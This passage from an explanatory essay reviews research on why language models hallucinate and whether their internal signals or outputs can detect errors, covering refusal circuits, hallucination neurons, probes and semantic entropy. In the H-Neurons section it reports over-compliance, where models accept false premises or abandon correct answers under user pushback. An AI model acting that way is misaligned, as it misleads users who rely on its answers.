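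A larger model may not help here. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that hallucinations became more common as the competing knowledge became more popular and as models got bigger, though the models had at most 13 billion parameters. Even so, we shouldn't conclude from the study of scholarly references that size improves every kind of answer.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which one option is tempting but unworkable. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On these questions, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182. Both generate text one token at a time, so the generation procedure alone can't determine the error rate.

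I think the premise that models are insensitive to truth therefore fails in the sense that matters.

The claim that a single process can't be made more accurate holds only where writers have covered a fact too rarely for a model to learn it, or where they agree on something false. Even there, developers can change the training text, though fixing the problem just by making the model larger would be expensive. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising their largest model's score on rural school dropout from 0.43 to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly thirty times as many as it has.

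The other two premises depend on more than the meaning of "process." Whether there is an error floor is a mathematical question. Kalai and colleagues, for example, expect a model that has just finished pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear only once in its training text. Whether a floor is too high also depends on the use, and on whether the system may decline to answer or look things up. Whether anything inside a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is an empirical question, which researchers study with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. A shared process doesn't rule out such a signal, just as the researcher can estimate her standard error from the spread of the same 25 heights that produced her estimate.

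### Errors with a separate source

It is tempting to think that errors would be fixable if only they came from a process of their own. But whether errors have a separate source and whether anyone can reduce them are different questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Errors reduced | Errors persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Same process as correct results** | Weather forecasts: the same equations produce good and bad forecasts, and forecasts have become more accurate over the decades. | Visual illusions: ordinary vision makes two equal lines look unequal, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. |
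| **Separate process** | The Pentium division bug: missing entries in a lookup table spoiled a few divisions, and Intel corrected the table in later chips. | Tinnitus: people hear a ringing that no outside sound causes, and doctors usually can't stop it even when they find damage to the ear. |

People who ask whether a hallucination is a bug seem to have the Pentium's division bug in mind. Tinnitus shows that finding a separate cause isn't enough, because someone must also be able to act on it without damaging everything else.

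Machine translation offers a similar lesson. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a system that flagged suspicious translations and replaced them with alternatives from slightly altered versions of the same model. The share of correct translations among those flagged rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to about a third of their previous rate. The authors concluded that most had resulted from "bad luck" during generation, not from a deep defect in the model. The hardest to correct were translations with no connection to the source text, which probably came from near-duplicates in the training data. In other words, the errors with the most distinctive cause were the ones that best resisted this remedy. (Removing the duplicates and training again might have worked better.)

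### What a shared process does imply

Critics are right that there may be no component developers could remove to leave a model that outputs only truths. Developers probably won't eliminate hallucination by finding and deleting a single bug.

Knowing how an answer was produced also doesn't show that it is correct. If a model generates true and false references by the same procedure, a reader who knows that it generated a particular reference can infer only how often the model is right about such things. Even that estimate depends on which references the reader uses for comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study of scholarly references, averaged about 0.85 across all topics but scored 0.43 on rural school dropout, so a student working on that topic would be badly misled if she relied on the average. A chatbot's answer also doesn't come with the number of training documents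 behind it, whereas the researcher measuring heights can print her sample size next to her estimate.

Progress then has to show up as a lower error rate on a specified set of questions, reported with the share of questions the model declined to answer. No single answer, good or bad, can support or refute a claim of this kind. This progress is also less satisfying than repairing a faulty part, because nobody can promise a particular user that the next answer will be right.

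### When a lower rate isn't enough

Critics may reply that a lower error rate isn't a fix, and for some uses they are right. If a program set drug doses without a pharmacist checking them, halving its fatal mistakes would not make it acceptable. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer gains nothing from its accuracy about other people. A service that answers a million questions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong still gives a thousand wrong answers a day. As errors become rarer, users may also stop looking for them.

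In long tasks, a lower error rate at each step may make the difference between a useless system and a useful one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one mistake ruins the whole. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the task succeeds only about 37% of the time, which seems to support the critics. If that chance rises to 99.9%, the task succeeds about 90% of the time.

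The reply is weakest where mistakes do little harm or someone checks the output anyway. A historian who looks up every reference before citing it will save a good deal of time if 72% of a model's suggestions are sound instead of 30%, even though some are still wrong.

Rathkopf argues that science can often work this way. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist. He thinks such errors are inevitable, but that researchers can still draw reliable conclusions if they use what they already know about proteins to filter or qualify the output. He doesn't think a good track record is enough, because high accuracy on past cases doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones. His solution therefore works only in fields where much is already known. In other fields, researchers have little to check a model's output against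 and may not notice when it is wrong.

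## The case that errors have their own cause inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained models, so they can check whether a model contains a faulty part like the Pentium's incomplete lookup table. Some report components that are unusually active when a model hallucinates, or that determine whether it answers at all. Both critics and defenders of language models mostly assume that no such faulty part exists.

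To hallucinate, a model has to answer instead of saying "I don't know", and the answer has to be false. These may have different causes. A component that made DeepSeek-V3 attempt questions about unknown birthdays would explain why it gave a date for Adam Kalai's birthday, but not why it gave 3 July.

Researchers also have to distinguish causes from indicators, since a component can be more active during errors without causing them. To test whether it is a cause, they raise or lower its activity while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

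### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, handles questions about people. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a substitute for part of the model that expresses the model's activity as a combination of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the team graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in Claude itself.

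One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When the team gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user talking to an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph for the apology suggests the following steps:

1. Features related to sport make the name of a sport more likely.
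2. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer". This group makes an apology more likely, and it is active by default, whatever the user asks.
3. The name activates an "unknown name" group, which strengthens the "can't answer" group.
4. The push towards an apology outweighs the push towards a sport.

The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan, by contrast, activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

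The researchers then looked at a hallucination. They asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who called language models dream machines, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a misfire of the circuit.

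The team tested the explanation by changing the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude hallucinates |
| A paper by Karpathy | Greatly weaken "known answer" | Claude eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Claude sometimes outputs words such as "Hypothetical" |
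| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Claude still doesn't decline |

The first four results fit the explanation and the last doesn't. The researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests to them that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for even a short prompt takes a person a few hours. Claude's answer about Karpathy's paper is the only natural hallucination they report tracing with this method, so nobody knows what share of Claude's false answers arises the same way.

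One case is enough to show that a transformer can learn a mechanism for declining to answer. But the "known answer" features were active both when Claude was right about Jordan and when it was wrong about Karpathy, so the circuit separates answering from declining much better than it separates true answers from false ones. Once the refusal was suppressed, Claude seems to have picked a well-known paper in Karpathy's field, which Lindsey and colleagues call a reasonable guess. The same guess would have been correct if they had asked about one of that paper's authors.

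### Known and unknown names in other models

The Anthropic study built on earlier work with open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Then they searched the model's activity for features that were active for only one group.

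They found features that worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up film *20 Angry Men*. The best features appeared in the middle layers, after the model had processed the name and before it produced an answer.

Next, the team asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered its parameters so it could no longer represent that feature, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly across all 100 questions. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

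The "unknown" feature also affected recall by reducing attention to the name in the later components that normally retrieve facts about it. So recognition may influence which facts a model retrieves as well as whether it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues had identified the features with tools trained on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned as an assistant. The same features controlled refusals in the finished assistant, so fine-tuning had apparently put an existing mechanism to a new use.

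Some models don't decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including some about obscure facts that had probably been in its training data. One asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended.

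Kazei looked for a feature specific to wrong answers and didn't find one. He argues that the model attempts an answer by default, and that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt made without the fact. He did find a direction in the model's activity that controls refusal. Pushing the activity one way made most wrong answers begin like refusals, although only about a third ended as refusals and the others went back to answering. Pushing it the other way turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers intact. He concludes that the direction controls how the reply begins, not the knowledge behind it. This is a single-author study of small models, and Qwen graded its own answers, though two other AI systems mostly agreed with the grades.

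### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate.

To find these neurons, they put questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to a model ten times each. They kept 1,000 that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without once declining. They had GPT-4o mark the words that contained the answer, such as a name. For those words and for the rest of the response, they calculated how much each neuron contributed to the output of its layer:

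$$\text{contribution of neuron } j=\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here h is the layer's output vector, h⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that neuron j supplies, and the bars denote the magnitude of each vector. They then trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from these contributions, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. In the largest models, about one neuron in 100,000 was an H-Neuron.

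The team tested the classifiers on new answers, half of them right and half wrong. On TriviaQA, the classifier using the H-Neurons of Llama-3.3-70B labeled 82.7% correctly, compared with 68.4% for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The gap was wider on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", where the H-Neurons scored 96.7% and random neurons 69.6%. But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons scored only 43.1% on invented things, which was worse than both random neurons (50.6%) and chance. The random neurons' 68.4% on TriviaQA suggests that information about errors is spread widely through the network.

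Another problem is that the team kept only questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so the wrong answers all came from harder questions. The H-Neurons may therefore respond to unfamiliar subjects rather than to false answers, which would make them more like Ferrando's "unknown" feature than a cause of false answers.

When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3, higher factors generally made models more compliant. The models more often accepted a false premise, trusted a misleading passage or dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The team calls this over-compliance and regards answering without knowing as one form of it, but didn't claim that the neurons store errors.

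The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, and fine-tuning had changed them less than most other neurons. The team infers that these neurons form in pretraining, which fits Ferrando's finding that fine-tuning reuses features the model already had.

### Silencing the neurons

If the H-Neurons produced false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and a medical version called MedGemma. They first confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations. For Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

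But of the 22 neurons that the method picked for Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had close substitutes, neurons whose activity rose and fell with theirs but which the method had left out. A classifier that has to keep its list short may use one neuron from such a group and ignore the rest, and which one it uses is largely a matter of chance. So when the team repeated the selection on resampled data, they got partly different neurons each time, and no neuron appeared for all three sets.

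Silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing randomly chosen neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not be specific to the selected neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activity gave 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues regard the statistically significant drop as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect. But if these neurons caused errors, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The researchers also didn't check whether silencing the neurons had damaged the model's other abilities, which could explain a drop this small.

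The result doesn't settle the matter, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong. With its H-Neurons silenced, it gets the same 50 right, declines 20 and gets 30 wrong. Its accuracy is still 50%, although it hallucinates 40% less often. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that H-Neurons make answers false, but it only weakly tests whether they make a model answer when it shouldn't.

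Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, also silenced such neurons, in three models and on six kinds of task. The rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from no change, and tripling the neurons' activity had no greater effect. They conclude that the neurons indicate hallucination but don't control it. However, several of their tasks give a model little room to decline. A model that has to say whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative will give one answer or the other, so a weaker tendency to comply would hardly affect its score.

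*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar result on medical questions. Changing the selected neurons moved the output only slightly more than changing random ones (0.012 against 0.008 on the study's scale), and stronger interventions didn't reliably change whether answers were correct.

### One cause or several

Vaddi and Vaddi mainly tested whether neurons that predict errors on one subject also predict them on another. They trained a classifier on each of six tasks, including general knowledge, law, school science and the detection of security flaws in code, and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others, not much better than guessing. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in each direction. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons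 it associated with errors in code were more active when the model judged the moral questions correctly. Some comparisons used as few as 26 answers, so single figures like this one may be flukes.

This may not contradict the finding by Gao's team that classifiers trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, since both kinds of question ask for a short fact. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including wrong moral judgements and overlooked flaws in programs. It would be surprising if one set of neurons predicted all of these errors.

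Even errors of fact may arise in more than one way. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted the features of Gemma 2 into 270 groups and labelled each by what it appears to do. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, groups associated with checking claims were less active in false answers, and groups that look up facts were more active. On NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions, the lookup groups were also active in false answers but were poorly coordinated. The group labelled "Country Identification" was more active in false answers on the first test but in true answers on the second, so it isn't a general source of falsehood.

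Sun and colleagues also report the clearest success at improving factual answers. They strengthened some groups, suppressed others that were overactive in hallucinated answers, and got higher accuracy on three tests in two sizes of Gemma 2. This shows that silencing a handful of neurons, which may not work very well, isn't the only possible intervention. Because they made both changes together, the gain may have come from better recall rather than from removing a cause of error.

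### Models that look at pictures

The strongest evidence for a separate cause comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They focused on absent objects that often appear with the ones shown, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. A model hallucinates if it says yes to an absent object.

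For each question, the researchers ran the model normally, then again with enough noise added to the image data to reduce its answers to chance. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one component to its normal activity to see how far this moved the answer. Some components had more effect on questions the model had got right, and the researchers call these the grounding pathway. Others had more effect when the model had hallucinated, and these make up the hallucination pathway, which contained between 6 and 30 components, depending on the model.

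Turning down the hallucination pathway cut hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Turning down the same number of random components didn't help. No experiment on H-Neurons has produced comparable results.

But a yes-or-no question allows only two kinds of mistake, so if false yeses become rarer and overall accuracy doesn't improve, the model must be answering "no" more often when the object is there. The pathway may therefore make models too ready to say yes, much as over-compliance makes them too ready to answer. It also doesn't cause all visual errors. The same intervention reduced mistakes about relations between objects by 36–47% in three of the five models, but had little effect on mistakes about attributes in most of them.

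The grounding pathway also contributed to the errors. When the models answered correctly, most of its components pushed towards the truth, but when they hallucinated, two-thirds or more pushed towards the false answer. This is partly an effect of the method, since restoring a component tends to move a model back towards its original answer, which was wrong in those cases. Still, the components that normally connect an answer to the picture helped produce the false one, so even here right and wrong answers depend on many of the same components.

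### What researchers have located

There is fairly good evidence that some models contain a mechanism that controls whether they answer, and that they can hallucinate when it fails to make them decline. The H-Neurons may be part of such a mechanism, but experiments haven't shown this so far. In text models, nobody has found a component whose function is to produce falsehoods.

When a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, the error may have no separate cause inside the model. Australia is a familiar name, so a "known entity" feature would presumably allow an answer whether the model outputs Canberra or Sydney. An ordinary association between a country and its best-known city probably raises Sydney's score, and that same association gives the right answer when a user asks where the Opera House is. A developer who removed the association to fix the error would also lose that correct answer.

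When a model has never learned a fact, the problem is even less like a faulty component. The missing fact resembles a missing entry in the Pentium's table, but Intel knew which entries were missing and what belonged in them. A language model is missing far more facts, including the birthdays of nearly everyone alive.

These findings therefore help more with getting a model to abstain than with making its answers accurate. Strengthening Claude's default refusal would probably stop it from inventing some papers, but it wouldn't teach it what Karpathy wrote. It might also make Claude refuse questions it now answers correctly, when they are about people whose names only weakly activate the "known answer" features.

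## Whether internal signals separate wrong answers from right ones

Developers can catch an error without knowing its cause. If a model's activations tend to look different when its answer is wrong, a program can read them and warn the user, even if changing them wouldn't correct the answer. Such a difference would also be some evidence that right and wrong answers come from different learned mechanisms. But the activations might only reflect how obscure the question is, since models make more errors on obscure questions.

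### How researchers train and score a probe

To train a probe, researchers ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. For each response, they record the activations at one layer of the network and one token of the text. This gives them a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

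$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b until wrong answers tend to score near 1 and right ones near 0. The language model's own parameters stay the same. The researchers then test the probe on questions they didn't use to train it.

Studies usually report an AUROC, which is how often a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks answers, but the number of false alarms also depends on the score that triggers a warning and on how common errors are.

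Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token's activations it uses. Earlier researchers had often used the last token of the response. If a model outputs "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token comes well after the answer, so the team used the activations at "Hartford" instead. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones from 0.71 to 0.85. Among the methods they compared that used only the model's output, the best scored 0.75. The probe's advantage over these methods was smaller for Llama 3, at 0.83 against 0.79.

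A probe that read Mistral's activations at the end of the question, before the model had output anything, scored 0.76. It must have picked up how likely the model was to get the question right, since there was no false statement to detect yet. In the Australia example, such a probe would give the same output whether the model then randomly produced Canberra or Sydney.

Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained on one task worked on another only if both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models have several distinct signals of correctness and no universal one. In some cases, a model's activations favoured the correct answer to a question while the model kept generating a wrong one.

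### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use to compare several answers to one question, works without a probe. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. The program estimates the probability of each group, for instance from its share of the answers, and then calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups. It uses the standard formula for entropy, where p(c) is the probability of group c:

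$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

If six answers out of ten give Canberra and four give Sydney, the entropy is about 0.97 bits. Ten different dates for someone's birthday give 3.32 bits. Ten answers that all name Canberra give zero, however much their wording varies. (Without the grouping, ten different wordings would also give 3.32 bits, and the program would flag a model that never wavered.)

Ten answers that all name Sydney also have zero entropy. The method can detect when a model is guessing, but not when it gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for errors that vary with the random seed, so consistent errors fall outside its intended scope.

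Developers can also ask a model whether a statement is false. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite true sentences as false ones and later asked it to identify the false ones. It caught 22% of them when it answered directly and 58% when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and produced these falsehoods on request, so the figures are weak evidence about the unprompted errors of current models.

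### Guesses and misleading associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not what it recalls is true. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but many texts mention him together with Chicago, where he lived and worked. The same association would give the right answer if the question were where he taught law. (The paper's own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, which he didn't. People make errors by association too.)

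The team calls this an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned little about the subject and outputs something that merely fits the sentence, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of someone called Brenda Johnston.

The team gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. LLaMA got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong. The team then ran the model again while preventing later tokens from drawing on the person's name, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, the team classified the error as an associated hallucination, and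 otherwise as an unassociated one. Of LLaMA's errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

Inside LLaMA, associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. Activations at the name were about as strong for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and up to 5% weaker for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25 of 32, activations at the last token of the prompt varied widely among correct answers and just as widely among associated hallucinations. They stayed more alike among unassociated hallucinations, probably because the wording of the prompt affected them more than the name did.

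Some of this resemblance comes from the sorting rule. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so information from the name was bound to flow strongly in both. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to interventions that the rule didn't use, whose results are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token disrupted correct answers and associated hallucinations in similar ways and had much less effect on unassociated ones.

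The detectors struggled with associated hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of hallucination from correct answers:

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

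A score of 0.69 is better than guessing, so the activations differ a little, but a detector this weak would wrongly flag many correct answers. At one threshold, the detector caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. If 1,000 answers included 100 associated hallucinations and 900 correct answers, it would catch 60 of the errors and flag about 290 correct answers. If the 100 errors were unassociated hallucinations instead, it would catch 87 and flag about 70 correct answers.

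The team also trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers. Similarly, Claude's "known answer" features were active both when it was right about Michael Jordan and when it was wrong about Andrej Karpathy.

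Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but the share was higher for questions about well-known people. For the people whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the people with the most views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. Users probably ask more about well-known people, so associated hallucinations may be more common in ordinary use than in this test. But the study covers only four kinds of fact about people, and a different cut-off would have moved some errors from one class to the other.

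### Confident errors about facts a model can state

A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago may or may not also have learned the right answer. To study only facts that a model could state, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that it answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the questions again after some irrelevant text, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The added text made the models get some of them wrong.

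The researchers then checked whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. They chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10–40% of the wrong answers were still above it. In the version of Mistral tuned as an assistant, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. These confident errors weren't just noise, because many of the same questions produced them again when the team used a second irrelevant text. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for errors picked at random.

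In a follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used more ordinary prompts and found that models got 3–14% of such facts wrong. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. (The second prompt also contained fewer worked examples, so the instruction may not be to blame.)

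The team then tested whether these errors differed internally from errors about facts the model had never got right. They calculated the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations as it answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors about known facts but only 5–7% of the others, which suggests that the right answer was available inside the model for many of the errors about known facts. A probe trained on errors from one style of prompt also worked nearly as well on errors from other styles, so the errors probably have something in common, even though different prompts caused errors on different questions.

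In an earlier experiment, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of prompts that asked Llama2-7B-chat for the same fact, where only one prompt got the right answer. Completing "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model correctly gave mathematics. Asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field?", it answered that this was unclear. The paper converted the activations after each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. At its peak before the final layer, the right answer ranked first in 78% of cases when the model went on to give it, and in 31% when it didn't. In most of the failures, the model hadn't retrieved the fact, but occasionally it had and later layers suppressed it.

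A classifier could tell right outputs from wrong ones 88% of the time from how a token's probability changed from layer to layer. The obscurity of the subject can't explain this, because both prompts in a pair concerned the same fact. But their wording differed, so the classifier may partly have learned which wordings lead to errors. The team also counted expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant text as errors. Only about half of the errors they sorted by hand were wrong answers, and the others were probably easier for the classifier to detect.

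### Errors that a rephrasing corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeating each with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that change with the random seed, so "correctable" and "recurring" errors are clearer terms.

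With ten rephrasings, 62% of the wrong answers were correctable and 36% recurred. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once and never gave the right answer. When the prompt also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of recurring errors fell to 4%, and the share with some expression of uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the recurring errors, the model would express uncertainty when prompted this way.

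The few recurring errors that remained after this invitation were hard to detect. Seven published detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of the correctable errors, though results varied widely among detectors. Methods that read the model's internal states did better on recurring errors than on correctable ones. Methods that look for expressions of doubt in the answer did worst on recurring errors, which contain no such expressions.

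Calling these errors "correctable" overstates how easily rephrasing fixes them. For a typical question in this group, 17% of rephrasings got the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. A user who rephrased such a question once would probably get another wrong answer, and if the two answers differed, she wouldn't know which to believe. Some of the corrections may also have been lucky guesses. A model that picked someone's month of birth at random would be right at least once in thirty tries about 93% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that their rephrasings added no hints, but this doesn't rule out luck.

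### What activations add to the output

Activations are worth reading only if they carry information that is hard to get from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this by first building a strong predictor without them. It used the question, the text and length of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a probe and measured the improvement in AUROC:

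| Task and model | Output only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Both tasks came from cybersecurity. In the first, the model read a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its number in a standard catalogue. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The same numbers could appear in the detector's training and test data, so a detector could do well by learning which ones were real. For Qwen, a detector using only the number reached an AUROC of 0.983, so the activations could add almost nothing.

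Activations helped more on the multiple-choice questions. Llama often explained its choice, and once the output predictor used the full explanation, the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Earlier studies often compared probes with a single simple measure of the output, such as average token probability, which probably made the probes look more valuable than they were.

Flaws in the test data can also make probes look more accurate than they are. If the false answers in a dataset are longer than the true ones, for example, a probe may learn to recognise length. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tried to remove such clues, found that only two of the internal methods it tested, SAPLMA and DRIFT, reliably beat chance. Both averaged about 0.88 on one benchmark across twelve models. Five other published methods scored close to 0.5.

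A model can seem to know more than it shows if it leans towards one verdict when judging answers, whatever the answer is. Its stated judgements then look worse than the information behind them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most supposed hidden knowledge to this miscalibration, which developers can correct by adjusting the output probabilities. After the correction, probes still had an advantage of 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC over the model's own judgements.

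These results make probes less impressive as tools, but they don't support the argument that errors are undetectable. That argument depends on the premise that nothing in the system distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the output alone is enough to detect many errors, the premise is false for those errors.

### What each kind of error allows

At the level of learned mechanisms, the same-process claim is true of some errors and false of others:

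| Error | Same learned mechanisms as correct answers? | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A guess about an unfamiliar subject | Largely not, because the model makes much less use of the name | Probes, low token probability, disagreement between repeated answers |
| A misleading association with a familiar subject | Largely yes | Probes do little better than chance, so mainly an outside source |
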